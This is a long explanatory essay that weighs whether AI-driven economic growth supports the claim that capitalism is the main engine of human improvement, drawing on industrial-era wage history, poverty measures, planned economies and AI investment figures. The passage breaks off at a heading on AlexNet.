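# Does AI-driven economic growth support the claim that capitalism is the main engine of human improvement?

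## What the claim says and what would count as support

Capitalism is an economic system in which private owners hold most productive property, markets set prices, and firms invest for profit. Its defenders credit it with much of the improvement in human life since about 1800, when incomes and lifespans in Europe and North America began a long rise. They make the same case for recent decades. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, credits capitalism for an era in which the world's child mortality rate almost halved between 2002 and 2022.

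Defenders of capitalism now cite artificial intelligence as an example. Private companies competing for customers sell the leading systems, and defenders expect these systems to enrich ordinary people as steam power and electricity did. Critics reply that steam power did so only after decades of political struggle, and that nothing guarantees AI will do the same.

In this debate, human improvement means lasting gains in income, lifespan, health, knowledge and freedom. "Main engine" is harder to define, because people use such phrases to make claims of very different strength.

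### Contributed, contributed most, or enough

The modest version of the claim is that people would have gained less without markets. Human Progress, a website that documents rising living standards, makes roughly this claim when it attributes growth to the Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution and capitalism together. A bolder version, which fits the ordinary meaning of "main", is that markets contributed more than any other factor, including science, public health and government. The boldest version is that markets are enough, so that if property, prices and profit are left alone, improvement will follow without much help from unions, regulators or welfare programmes.

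Slogans tend to blur these versions of the claim. In *Capitalism*, the television journalist John Stossel (2026) writes that "nothing else works". This is a claim that markets are necessary for human improvement, although it sounds like the boldest version, that they are sufficient. Stossel also grants that pollution creates a real need for regulation, so he stops short of saying that markets are enough.

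Whether capitalism "contributed most" can depend on how we divide credit for effects that require more than one cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's income per person would be 100 with neither competitive markets nor public science, 120 with markets alone, 110 with science alone, and 200 with both. Together they add 100. Markets alone would add 20 and science alone 10. The other 70 appears only when both are present, because firms turn research into products. Weitze (2025) argues in *Causal Attribution Bounds* that a sound accounting must credit each cause with its individual effect but may divide the joint effect in any proportion. Markets' contribution can then be anywhere from 20 to 90, and science's from 10 to 80. "Markets contributed most" is therefore true under some sound accountings and false under others. It would be true under all of them only if markets' individual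 effect exceeded half the total gain.

Some philosophers deny that causes of particular events come in degrees. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, answer that people reason about causes in degrees and that doing so gives science useful information. Even if they are right, some causes may have no single correct percentage.

### The four links

Whatever its strength, the claim rests on a causal chain:

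1. Profit and competition lead firms to innovate.
2. Innovation raises productivity.
3. Higher productivity raises ordinary people's incomes.
4. Higher incomes make lives better.

Andrew Carnegie's steel business is often used to illustrate the early links. Michael Solon's *Preparing for AI Counterrevolution* reports that Carnegie cut the price of steel from $160 a ton in 1875 to $17 by 1898, and that cheap steel then went into railways, bridges and skyscrapers. Innovation can have effects far beyond the inventor's own firm because, as the Cato Institute's *Wealth Taxes, Competition, and Long-Term Prosperity* points out, only a small minority look for new technical solutions, but millions can copy and use what they find.

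Testing the chain requires measuring productivity and living standards. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. If a baker who makes 20 loaves an hour buys a better oven and then makes 30, the baker's productivity has risen by half. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Economists often divide it by population to get a rough measure of living standards, as Wynne and Derr do for the years since 1870 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. GDP per person is an average, so it can rise even if most people's incomes don't, and it largely misses the value of things people use for free.

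The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. It matters most at the third link, because average pay per hour equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share. If an economy produces $100 of output per hour and the labour share is 60%, workers get $60. If output per hour then rises to $120 while the labour share falls to 50%, workers still get $60, and the whole gain goes to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and other produced assets. Workers could still gain if the things they buy became cheaper relative to everything else. Even rising average pay would not show that a typical worker had gained, because an average hides differences between workers.

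### The argument from AI

*The AI Revolution Will Bring Prosperity* (Gramm and Solon, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal, is the best-known recent statement of the claim. Phil Gramm is an economist and former US senator, and Solon is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute. They write that British real wages doubled between 1840 and 1900, while the average lifespan rose from about 41 years to 50. In the United States, real income per person rose by 110% between 1865 and 1910. Old jobs disappeared throughout. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and employs 1.2% today, and the people who left farming found other work. Gramm and Solon conclude that people should expect the same from AI, since the past is the only guide to the future.

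Gramm and Solon's position is close to the claim that markets suffice. They credit industrial technology and the market system with a growth in productive capacity that no king, church or guild had achieved, and they expect a second economic miracle if governments let the market develop and absorb AI. They think unemployment benefits and similar relief have slowed workers' moves into new jobs. In a later article, *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, they warn that such safety nets could leave millions idle.

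Two of their figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The first is that the American economy has created 5.1 million better-paying jobs a month since 2000, against five million people who quit or lost one. The government survey behind numbers of this kind counts hires, including replacements for people who left, and does not record whether the new job pays more. The second is the British series, which begins in 1840 and so leaves out the disputed decades, when machines did the most damage to British textile workers' wages.

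Gramm went further in an April 2026 lecture at Washington University in St. Louis. According to Student Life's *Phil Gramm draws parallels between the Industrial Revolution and the AI boom* (2026), he said that every technology humanity had adopted had left it better off, but admitted that he could not foresee AI's course. Stephen Moore, co-founder of the advocacy group Unleash Prosperity, is less cautious, predicting in Fox Business' *AI could unleash ‘single greatest productivity revolution’ if Washington avoids overreach* that AI will halve the cost of building a home.

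James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute makes a more careful case in *AI*, an essay for The Dispatch. He treats AI as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, makes many industries more efficient and enables further inventions. If firms adopt AI broadly and train people to use it, he thinks annual American growth could be 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher than a forecast of about 1.8%. Over 30 years, an economy growing at 1.8% a year expands by about 71%, while one growing at 2.3%, the top of his range, expands by about 98%.

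To support the last link, from income to better lives, Pethokoukis cites a measure of welfare that the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built from consumption, life expectancy, leisure and inequality. Across 134 countries, it had a correlation of 0.95 with GDP per person, where 1 would mean that the two moved together perfectly. That is good evidence that rich countries are mostly good places to live, although part of the correlation arises because the measure includes consumption, which is higher in richer countries. The correlation also doesn't show what made the rich countries rich.

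The main gap in the argument from AI is between technology, which Pethokoukis defends, and capitalism. Extending his defence to capitalism requires evidence that markets, more than anything else, produced the technology and spread its benefits. Several of his examples, including the sequencing of the human genome and the internet, drew heavily on public money. He also concedes that the comparison with earlier inventions may not hold if machines replace human effort across the whole economy instead of adding to it.

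### The opposing view

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accept that technology has made people better off in the long run. *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (MIT News, 2023) quotes their book, *Power and Progress*, as saying that "we are greatly better off than our ancestors". They dispute the third link. In the book, they argue that the gains from higher productivity reached most people only where it was accompanied by new tasks for workers, organised power to counter that of employers, wider political representation, and regulation. Medieval windmills and watermills raised farm output, but landlords and the church took the proceeds. The cotton gin raised productivity in the American South, where enslaved people picked the cotton. The second case alone contradicts Gramm's "never", unless "humanity" excludes enslaved people.

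The most instructive example in Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) is cotton, because mechanization first created work for weavers and later hurt them. They report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by around 1795. Many spinners lost their work, but handloom weaving boomed because there was cheap yarn to weave. Then factory owners brought in power looms. Between 1806 and 1820 the real wages of handloom weavers fell by more than half. The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he retracted that view in a chapter published two years later.

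Wages can fall while productivity climbs because employers base pay on what one more worker would add, which economists call marginal productivity, rather than on average output per worker. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day and an eleventh would add 8. The owner will pay a weaver up to the value of 8 yards. New looms then let four people make 200 yards. Average output rises from 10 yards to 50, but a fifth person would add only 3, so the owner will now pay at most the value of 3 yards. Automation can avoid this result if it cuts prices so far that sales and hiring grow, or if it comes with new tasks in which people are useful. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that neither is automatic. Wages also depend on bargaining. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively.

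*Book review*, from the economics blog Noahpinion, calls some of the book's historical examples odd and its history questionable. The example of the weavers is harder to dismiss, because all the available data show that their wages collapsed. But weaving was only one trade, so their case doesn't show what happened to British workers as a whole.

Unions and votes can exist under capitalism, but they are not part of its definition. So if Acemoglu and Johnson are right, markets alone were not enough. Markets may still have contributed, possibly more than anything else.

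### A rule of evidence

Both camps can point to growth, so growth by itself cannot decide between them. The principle behind this is the law of likelihood. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* sets it out, an observation E supports one theory over an incompatible rival only if E is more probable given the first theory than given the second. The strength of the support is the ratio

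P(E | first theory) / P(E | rival theory).

A ratio of 1 means that the observation is useless for choosing between them, however impressive it looks.

Two theories might explain why a country's economy has grown fast. The market theory is that competition contributed most, and the science theory is that publicly funded research did. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two equally likely and judges that fast growth had a probability of 0.8 under either. The ratio of those probabilities is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the odds stay even. Fast growth might count heavily against a third theory, that the country was bound to stagnate, but it doesn't favor either of the first two over the other.

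In a more detailed version of the example, the government opened half its industries to competition and left research budgets alone, and growth picked up only in the opened industries. If this result had a probability of 0.6 under the market theory and 0.2 under the science theory, the ratio of 3 would bring the odds to three to one, raising the market theory's probability to 75%. Suppose researchers then found that, among the opened industries, only those that could draw on public research did well. If that finding had a probability of 0.3 under the market theory and 0.6 under the science theory, given the earlier findings, the odds would halve to 1.5 to one and the market theory's probability would fall to 60%.

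The numbers are invented, and in real cases they would be judgements. Strict followers of the law, known as likelihoodists, accept only probabilities that a theory fixes precisely, and no theory of capitalism fixes them that way. Classical statisticians reject the law altogether. It is still useful here because anyone who applies it to a fact must ask what the other side would have expected. For AI, the useful facts are the kind in the right-hand column.

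| Link | What most accounts expect | What would favour the market account |
|---|---|---|
| Profit to innovation | Private firms release better AI | Competing firms advance faster than state-backed projects with the same science to draw on |
| Innovation to productivity | AI systems pass harder tests | Output per hour rises most where firms adopt AI most, and beyond the earlier trend |
| Productivity to incomes | National income grows | Typical pay keeps up with productivity even where workers have little bargaining power |
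| Incomes to better lives | Richer countries are healthier | Health and learning improve among people whose incomes AI raised, beyond what public programmes explain |

### How much one case can show

AI is a single episode, and nobody can rerun the years since 2022 under a different economic system. Even if its record were perfect, it would add only one case to earlier ones such as electricity and the railways.

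It is also unfinished. Someone studying English weaving in 1795 would have concluded that machines were good for weavers, but by 1820 would have concluded the opposite. The pace of AI makes an early verdict even riskier. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports a July statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Acemoglu, who signed the statement and had long doubted the larger forecasts, told Guggenheim that the acceleration in AI's abilities over the previous year had surprised him.

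Much of the evidence comes from the United States, but the claim is about all of humanity. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some countries clearly lead in AI investment, performance and adoption. It asks whether AI might cause a second Great Divergence, historians' name for the period when Western incomes pulled ahead of the rest of the world's. If it did, American figures would be a poor guide to how most people in the world were faring.

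Growth alone also doesn't show what caused it. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, before its computers have made any worker more productive. A later rise in GDP might come from construction, better software, public research from decades earlier, or a recovery that would have happened anyway. Separating these causes requires comparing firms, industries and countries that use AI to different degrees.

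## How living standards rose after 1800, and how much markets explain

For most of history, incomes rose too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. In his final estimates, which HumanProgress' *Global income is rising* summarises, the economist Angus Maddison estimated that the world's GDP per person was $1,140 a year in 1800, $2,180 in 1900 and $13,172 in 2008, after adjusting for inflation. Income rose more than elevenfold over the whole period, mostly after 1900. Growth averaged about 0.65% a year in the nineteenth century and 1.7% a year between 1900 and 2008.

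*The Maddison Project* (GGDC, 2024), a notice from the Dutch research centre that publishes the data, reports that newer estimates leave the timing much the same. A few places grew before 1820, but the world economy accelerated only afterwards. The oldest figures are rough, but no plausible correction would remove an elevenfold rise. Researchers have to convert incomes from different countries and centuries into the prices of a benchmark year, and *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) examines the biases each choice of benchmark brings.

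### The fall in extreme poverty

Defenders of capitalism often use a chart that the psychologist Steven Pinker popularised in *Enlightenment Now* to show that the poor shared in this growth. In the chart, the share of people in extreme poverty, meaning below $1.90 a day in 2011 prices, starts at about 90% in the early 1800s and falls over the long run.

*Capitalism and extreme poverty* (Sullivan and Hickel, 2023) gives two reasons to distrust the chart. First, for the years before 1981 the chart relies on GDP, which leaves out much of what families grew or gathered for themselves. When a landowner encloses a forest and sells the timber, GDP rises, even if villagers lose their firewood and food. Indian GDP per person rose by 27% between 1870 and 1921, while famines killed tens of millions of people and life expectancy fell by a fifth. Second, the $1.90-a-day poverty line reflects prices across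 the whole economy, but poor people spend most of their money on food, fuel and housing.

Two economic historians, Robert Allen and Michail Moatsos, developed a measure that deals with the second problem. It counts people as extremely poor if they cannot afford the cheapest basket that supplies 2,100 calories, 50 grams of protein and 34 grams of fat a day, along with basic clothing, housing and fuel. By this measure, Moatsos estimates that 76% of the world was extremely poor in 1820 and 10% in 2018 (Rutar 2024, *Re-examining extreme poverty before and after the transition to capitalism, 1300s–1900s*). Sullivan and Hickel object that Moatsos, too, inferred what poor people earned from the growth of national income. Allen's estimates of extreme poverty in England, which use tables of what each social class earned, are far lower, at 20 to 30% in 1290 and 5 to 10% by 1688.

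Recent decades are also in dispute. Hickel argued in the Guardian in 2019 that 4.2 billion people live on less than $7.40 a day, many more than in 1981. The economist Noah Smith replies in *Against Hickelism* that a single high threshold misses most of the progress, because someone whose income rose from $1.90 to $7.39 a day would count as no better off. Smith looks at the whole distribution of incomes and finds that it moved upwards in most regions between 1975 and 2015, with Africa lagging. On balance, the large fall in poverty since the mid-twentieth century is much better established than the claim that 90% of people were destitute before capitalism. Nobody has shown that claim to be true, and Rutar, who defends capitalism's record, agrees with Sullivan and Hickel about that.

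### Why growth began and why it lasted

Incomes rose as capitalism spread, but science, schooling and elected government were spreading too. Economists and historians disagree about how much of the rise was due to capitalism.

Rutar credits markets with much of the rise in living standards. Drawing on both Marxist and mainstream historians, he argues that growth took off where producers had to compete in markets to survive. A peasant who eats what he grows can ignore his neighbour's better plough, but a tenant who must sell grain to pay the rent will be undercut if he does. By about 1600, the average English farm covered 72 acres, compared with 5 to 10 for a peasant smallholding, and output per worker in England was starting to pull away from the rest of Europe, apart from the Netherlands.

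Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt explain how competition among firms can keep growth going. In their 1992 model, a firm pays for research because a better product would let it take the market from the current leader and earn high profits until another firm overtakes it. If improvements arrive λ times a year and each one multiplies productivity by γ, then productivity grows at a yearly rate of about

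λ × ln γ.

An industry that makes a 10% improvement every five years (λ = 0.2, γ = 1.1) would grow by about 1.9% a year. Profit determines how much research firms do, and therefore how often improvements arrive. But in the model, the market may produce too little research, because inventors ignore the benefit to later inventors who build on their work. It may also produce too much, because inventors count the profits they take from the old leader as a gain, although society gains nothing from that transfer.

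*What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?* describes Allen's explanation for why people built the machines. He argues that people adopt inventions where prices make them worth buying, and that Britain had expensive labour and cheap coal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine costs £30 a year to run and replaces two workers. If each worker earns £20 a year, the owner saves £10 a year by installing it. If each earns £10, the owner loses £10 a year. Owners installed machines for profit, so capitalism gets some of the credit, but Britain had the coal because of its geology. Steam engines also contributed little at first. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*,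 Crafts (2020) attributes the delay to early engines that burned too much coal.

Acemoglu, Johnson and their co-author James Robinson credit inclusive institutions, meaning laws and political systems that protect ordinary people's property, let newcomers into trades and restrain rulers. Their best-known evidence comes from former colonies. Colonial powers tended to set up regimes that extracted wealth where malaria and yellow fever killed European settlers, while settlers in places where they survived secured courts and property rights for themselves. The places that were deadlier for settlers are poorer today. Edward Glaeser and colleagues replied that settlers also brought their education, which might explain the same pattern. Inclusive institutions and capitalism both involve private property, but capitalism can exist without inclusive institutions. The slave states of the American South,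 for example, had private property, markets and investment for profit, but excluded much of their population from all three.

Joel Mokyr's explanation depends least on capitalism. Earlier societies had bursts of invention that faded, and Mokyr asks why the Industrial Revolution's did not. He credits the growth of useful knowledge, as people increasingly tested what worked and shared the results. Crafts takes up this explanation and cites British patents from 1702 to 1841. Inventors had obtained half of the most important patents by 1794, but half of all patents came after 1823, as one would expect if later inventors were refining earlier breakthroughs. Universities, learned societies and state laboratories can all produce useful knowledge, though someone still has to apply it.

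In *Liberalism Caused the Great Enrichment*, Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian at the Cato Institute, rejects most of these explanations. She argues that a cause of the growth after 1800 must itself have been new. Ancient Rome had good property rights, China had long canals, Italy had science and Portugal had an empire, but none of them grew rich in the modern way. She also argues that saving and investment alone could not have caused the growth, because each additional machine of the same kind adds less than the one before. She attributes the growth to the new liberal idea that ordinary people needed nobody's permission to speak, trade or start a business. She rejects "capitalism" as a name for the cause because she finds capitalism in Mesopotamia in 2000 BCE.

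Her argument eliminates the older causes one at a time, so it shows only that none of them was enough by itself. Property rights, science, coal and high wages may all have existed somewhere before, but Britain could have been the first place to have them together. In that case, much of the growth came from the combination, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it among the causes. The timing is also a problem for her argument, because several of the liberal reforms she lists, such as the abolition of Caribbean slavery and the free import of wheat, came decades after British industry had begun to mechanise. Profit or competition plays a part in most of these accounts, which is good evidence that markets contributed but much weaker evidence that they contributed most.

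### Engels' pause

In Britain, the first industrial country, workers waited decades for a full share of the gains. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the poverty of English workers. The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and the average real wage did not grow. Meanwhile, the return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth.

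Allen attributes stagnant wages to a shortage of capital. The new technology raised output only if someone also invested in machines, and in houses and roads for the growing industrial towns, and extra workers were a poor substitute for this capital. He puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at about 0.2. At that value, if wages rose by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms would increase capital per worker by only about 2%. Owners of capital could therefore earn high returns while wages stood still.

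Workers on average saved nothing, so the money for investment had to come from capitalists and landlords. Allen estimates the relationship as

investment / GDP = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share.

If profits and rents each took 20% of national income, investment would be about 6.7% of GDP. If profits took 40% and rents 10%, it would be about 9.2%. High profits during the pause in wage growth thus financed the capital that eventually ended it. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to go with the new technology, and wages began to keep pace with productivity. If Allen is right, the inequality was part of how growth happened.

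Crafts thinks Allen overstated the pause. Using Allen's method, he finds that output per worker rose 39%, not 46%. He also points out that the 12% rise in wages is based on another historian's price index, and that the rise is 18% with Allen's own index. More importantly, he concludes from newer GDP estimates that the labour share barely fell. The table gives his figures, with the labour shares he attributes to Allen's 2009 paper in the last column.

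| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real earnings (1770 = 100) | Labour share, Crafts | Labour share, Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 61.0% | 56.5% |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 59.0% | 48.3% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 59.2% | 49.0% |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 60.2% | 44.4% |

Earnings could lag behind output while the labour share held steady because the goods workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. Suppose a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth a day, which sells for 10 pence a yard, and earns 60 pence. Then a new machine doubles output to 20 yards and competition halves the price to 5 pence. The cloth still sells for 100 pence in total and the weaver still earns 60, so the labour share stays at 60%. But if bread costs the same as before, the weaver can buy no more of it. Some of the gain went to foreigners who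 bought British cloth. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of Britain's exports fell by 44% relative to that of its imports.

Crafts finds that the profit share did rise, from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords. He also thinks workers did well considering how fast the population was growing. Its growth rate had risen from 0.36% a year to 1.13%. Based on the pattern of earlier centuries, that increase would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, but they rose by 12%. This is one of the better pieces of evidence for industrial growth in the disputed decades, although it does not separate the effects of markets from those of technology.

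Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) that there was not enough new output for either workers or owners to capture. Productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, and the country also faced war debts and bad harvests. He is right about productivity, and Crafts gives the same figure. But low productivity growth explains only why wages rose slowly, not why they rose more slowly than output. On Crafts's figures, output per worker rose 25% between 1770 and 1830, while real earnings rose only 14%. Allen's model reproduces this pause in wage growth without the wars or bad harvests. Atkinson also suggests distrusting the idea of an "Engels' pause" because of its name, but Allen's evidence is wage and output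 statistics, which don't depend on Engels's politics.

The pause was probably real but smaller than the famous figures suggest. A few historians doubt that it happened at all. Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35%, which would nearly close the gap or reverse it. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage data.

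Explanations of why wages caught up also differ. Allen argues that capital became plentiful. In Crafts's figures, productivity growth sped up after 1830 as steam power spread, so there was more to share. Other historians point to cheap American grain, which arrived after 1870 and increased what wages could buy. Acemoglu and Johnson stress new tasks and workers' ability to push for a share of the gains. New kinds of work did appear early, as shown by the growth of the lower middle class from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Workers' political power came too late to have started the recovery, because real wages were already growing by around 1% a year between 1830 and 1860, when most working men could not vote. It may have helped from 1860 to 1900, when more men gained the vote, unions grew, and wages rose faster than output per worker, though cheap grain could account for some of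 that too.

None of this prevented the decline of handloom weaving. Weavers' money wages rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830. The number of weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

### Planned economies and steered markets

The Soviet Union did well for a while without capitalism, although economies without it should do badly if it is the main engine of improvement. From 1928 the state owned nearly all industry, set prices and invested heavily in steel, machinery and power stations. Industrial output grew quickly for decades, but with terrible human suffering, including the famine of 1932–33, in which millions died. Growth later slowed, and by the 1980s it had nearly stopped.

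William Easterly and Stanley Fischer argued in the 1990s that part of the problem was a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which Allen also found in industrial Britain. Machines could not easily replace labour, so each time planners added more machines, they gained less. Better technology could have helped, and the Soviet Union had excellent scientists. But a factory manager who met the plan's targets had little to gain from a risky new method, and no rival could put the factory out of business. The Soviet case suggests that a state can build up capital and knowledge without markets, but will struggle to use them to make steadily better products. This supports Aghion and Howitt's view of competition and is evidence against the idea that useful knowledge alone explains the rise in living standards.

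Korea allows a closer comparison, because its two halves shared a language, a culture and a history until 1945. The capitalist South is now many times richer than the centrally planned North. But during the South's decades of fastest growth, its government controlled the banks, directed cheap loans to chosen manufacturers, protected them from imports and pressed them to export. The firms were private and still had to compete for customers abroad, but officials had a large say in which industries grew.

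Smith argues in *Against Hickelism* that every country that has succeeded in reducing poverty has mixed private business with an active government. His examples include Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and India. McCloskey credits India's growth to the liberal reforms that began in 1991, but the economists Dani Rodrik and Arvind Subramanian found that it took off around 1980, when the government became friendlier to existing businesses without opening up markets very much. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the view that free markets alone were responsible.

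China is the largest case. After 1978 its government let private firms operate, sold off state enterprises and invited foreign investment. McCloskey estimates that income rose more than 20-fold as a result. On the World Bank's $1.90 measure, extreme poverty fell from 88% of the population in 1981 to zero by 2018. Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China*, question this account because the World Bank's line ignores differences in the cost of basic needs. Measured with the basic-needs basket, only 0.2% of people were in extreme poverty in 1990. The share jumped to 68% in 1995, as the state dismantled its system of cheap food, and was still 24% in 2005.

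Much depends on the figure for 1990, and Moatsos himself has doubted it. Shops may not have had goods to sell at the official prices, so families that could afford rice on paper may still have gone hungry. Sullivan and Hickel answer that the socialist system generally delivered essential goods. Moatsos also writes that whether the developing world met the United Nations' goal of halving extreme poverty between 1990 and 2015 depends on how one treats the Chinese data from before 1995.

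China's market reforms may have made food less affordable for a time, but they raised incomes far above anything central planning had achieved, and planning had caused the famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions. China's experience is therefore evidence that markets work better than command planning, but not that they work better without government steering, because local governments had strong industrial policies throughout the reforms and the central government promoted exports.

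### Wages, heights and famines since the sixteenth century

All of these comparisons cover the past two centuries. Sullivan and Hickel argue that this leaves out most of capitalism's history, which they date from the long sixteenth century, about 1450 to 1640. Their main measure is the welfare ratio, which divides what an unskilled city labourer would earn in 250 days by the yearly cost of a subsistence basket for a family of four. A labourer on 4 pence a day would earn 1,000 pence, so if the basket cost 800 pence, the ratio would be 1.25. A ratio below 1 means that the wage could not cover the family's basic needs. They also use men's average heights, which reflect childhood nutrition, and records of deaths and famines.

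In "Capitalism and extreme poverty", Sullivan and Hickel found that entry into the capitalist world economy was associated with wages below subsistence, shorter people and more early deaths in all five regions they studied. Western Europe had 16 famine years in the 1400s and 61 in the 1600s. In the 1520s, Mexican workers under forced labour received 3% of a subsistence basket. Sullivan and Hickel argue that lasting progress began only in the 1880s in northwestern Europe and in the mid-twentieth century elsewhere. They associate it with unions, socialist parties and anti-colonial movements, which won redistribution and public services, but concede that its causes need more research. They also call the assumed 250-day working year arbitrary and warn that wage records from monasteries and colonial trading companies may not be typical.

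Rutar accepts much of the data but interprets it differently. European wages were high in the 1400s because the Black Death had made labour scarce, and he argues that they would have fallen as the population recovered, whatever the economic system. When they did fall, they held up best in London, Antwerp and Amsterdam, where capitalism was most advanced. England and the Netherlands were also the first countries to escape famine. The average height of European men stayed between 169 and 171 centimetres from the twelfth century to the eighteenth, and did not collapse when capitalism supposedly arrived.

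Rutar's best evidence comes from Japan, which Sullivan and Hickel left out although it appears in a dataset they used. Japan had little contact with the West until 1853, so Western capitalism can't have impoverished it before then. But unskilled Japanese labourers lived below subsistence throughout the period 1741 to 1865, and their living standards rose once the country began to industrialise. In the Aztec Empire, too, about 51% of people were below the line just before the Spanish conquest. India supports Sullivan and Hickel better, and Rutar agrees that living standards there were higher before colonial rule and fell after it.

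The two sides disagree partly because they define capitalism differently. Sullivan and Hickel count Europe's colonial empires as part of capitalism from the start, so they attribute the harm done by conquest to it. Rutar treats sustained growth in output per person as the distinguishing sign of capitalism, so he excludes Spain's empire because Spain was not growing. His test makes it almost impossible for capitalism to fail, since an economy that stagnates doesn't count as capitalist. If capitalism means private owners investing for profit and selling in markets, it covers some of the colonial harm but not all of it. Spain's forced labour in Mexico mostly falls outside this definition, but the British East India Company and the sugar plantations of the Caribbean fall within it because private investors ran them for profit. Any account of what capitalism did should therefore include their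 victims.

The dispute over when progress began is easier to settle, because both proposed dates can be right. Allen found that British wages started to climb steadily around 1840. The later date, the 1880s, is when wages in northwestern Europe passed their peak from the fifteenth century, an unusually good period.

### The earlier pattern as a benchmark

Britain's experience suggests that, under capitalism, a major technology disrupts some workers' lives well before it brings broad gains. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam had its largest effect on British productivity only in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Electricity and computers also took decades to raise productivity. In Britain, power looms destroyed the weavers' trade while most of the economy still worked by hand. The broad gains that followed were large, and higher incomes later helped pay for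 better health.

A weaver who was 20 in 1805, when weavers' pay peaked, was 55 by the time average wages began to rise steadily. Most of the benefit went to the weaver's children and grandchildren, who did other jobs. If AI follows the same pattern, several years of stagnant wages would not refute the claim that capitalism improves lives.

AI may not follow this pattern, however. Crafts warns against using the Industrial Revolution as a template for a technology that raises productivity quickly, because British productivity and the pressure on most workers both grew slowly. The recovery also depended on capital becoming plentiful and on employers needing people for new tasks as machines took over old ones, and neither is guaranteed to happen again.

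## Who built AI: profit, public money and the state

The first step in the argument is that profit and competition drive innovation, and AI seems to support it well. Private companies build the leading systems, compete for the same customers and spend far more on AI than any government does. But they started from decades of research that universities and governments kept going when few investors wanted it.

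### Why companies spend so much

Most of the money goes on data centres, the buildings full of chips that train AI models and run them for customers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The companies' forecasts for the whole year total between $720 billion and $740 billion, nearly three times the level of two years ago according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Some of this pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the total is still far more than the roughly $300 billion in today's money that the United States spent on the Apollo Moon programme over more than a decade.

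A company will pay for a risky project if the possible rewards, weighted by their probability, exceed the cost. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion and has a 30% chance of earning $50 billion. The expected return is $15 billion, so the project is worth funding even though it will probably fail. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, spread their money over many such bets and expect a few winners to cover the losses.

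Companies also spend on AI to protect their existing profits from rivals. If a competitor's better AI model would take $8 billion of a firm's profits, a new model that prevents that loss is worth $8 billion to the firm, even if it attracts no new customers. Users may gain from this competition, but some of the spending only moves profits from one company to another, which is the waste that Aghion and Howitt's economic model allows for.

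Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, thanks to demand from businesses (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. According to Anthropic (2026), investors paid about $93.5 billion in the public offering, and seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares.

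Anthropic also reported a loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but most of it came from accounting rules. The company had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and as the shares rose in value, the notes counted as a larger debt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable and puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion.

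Its plans still depend on growth that has not happened yet. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the company's filing. Those leases equal about six years of sales at the third-quarter revenue Mowshowitz gives, $16.8 billion. The seven partners all make chips or rent out computing power, so some of the money they invested will return to them as orders. Expected profit explains why companies are spending on this scale, but nobody yet knows whether the spending will be profitable.

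### AlexNet

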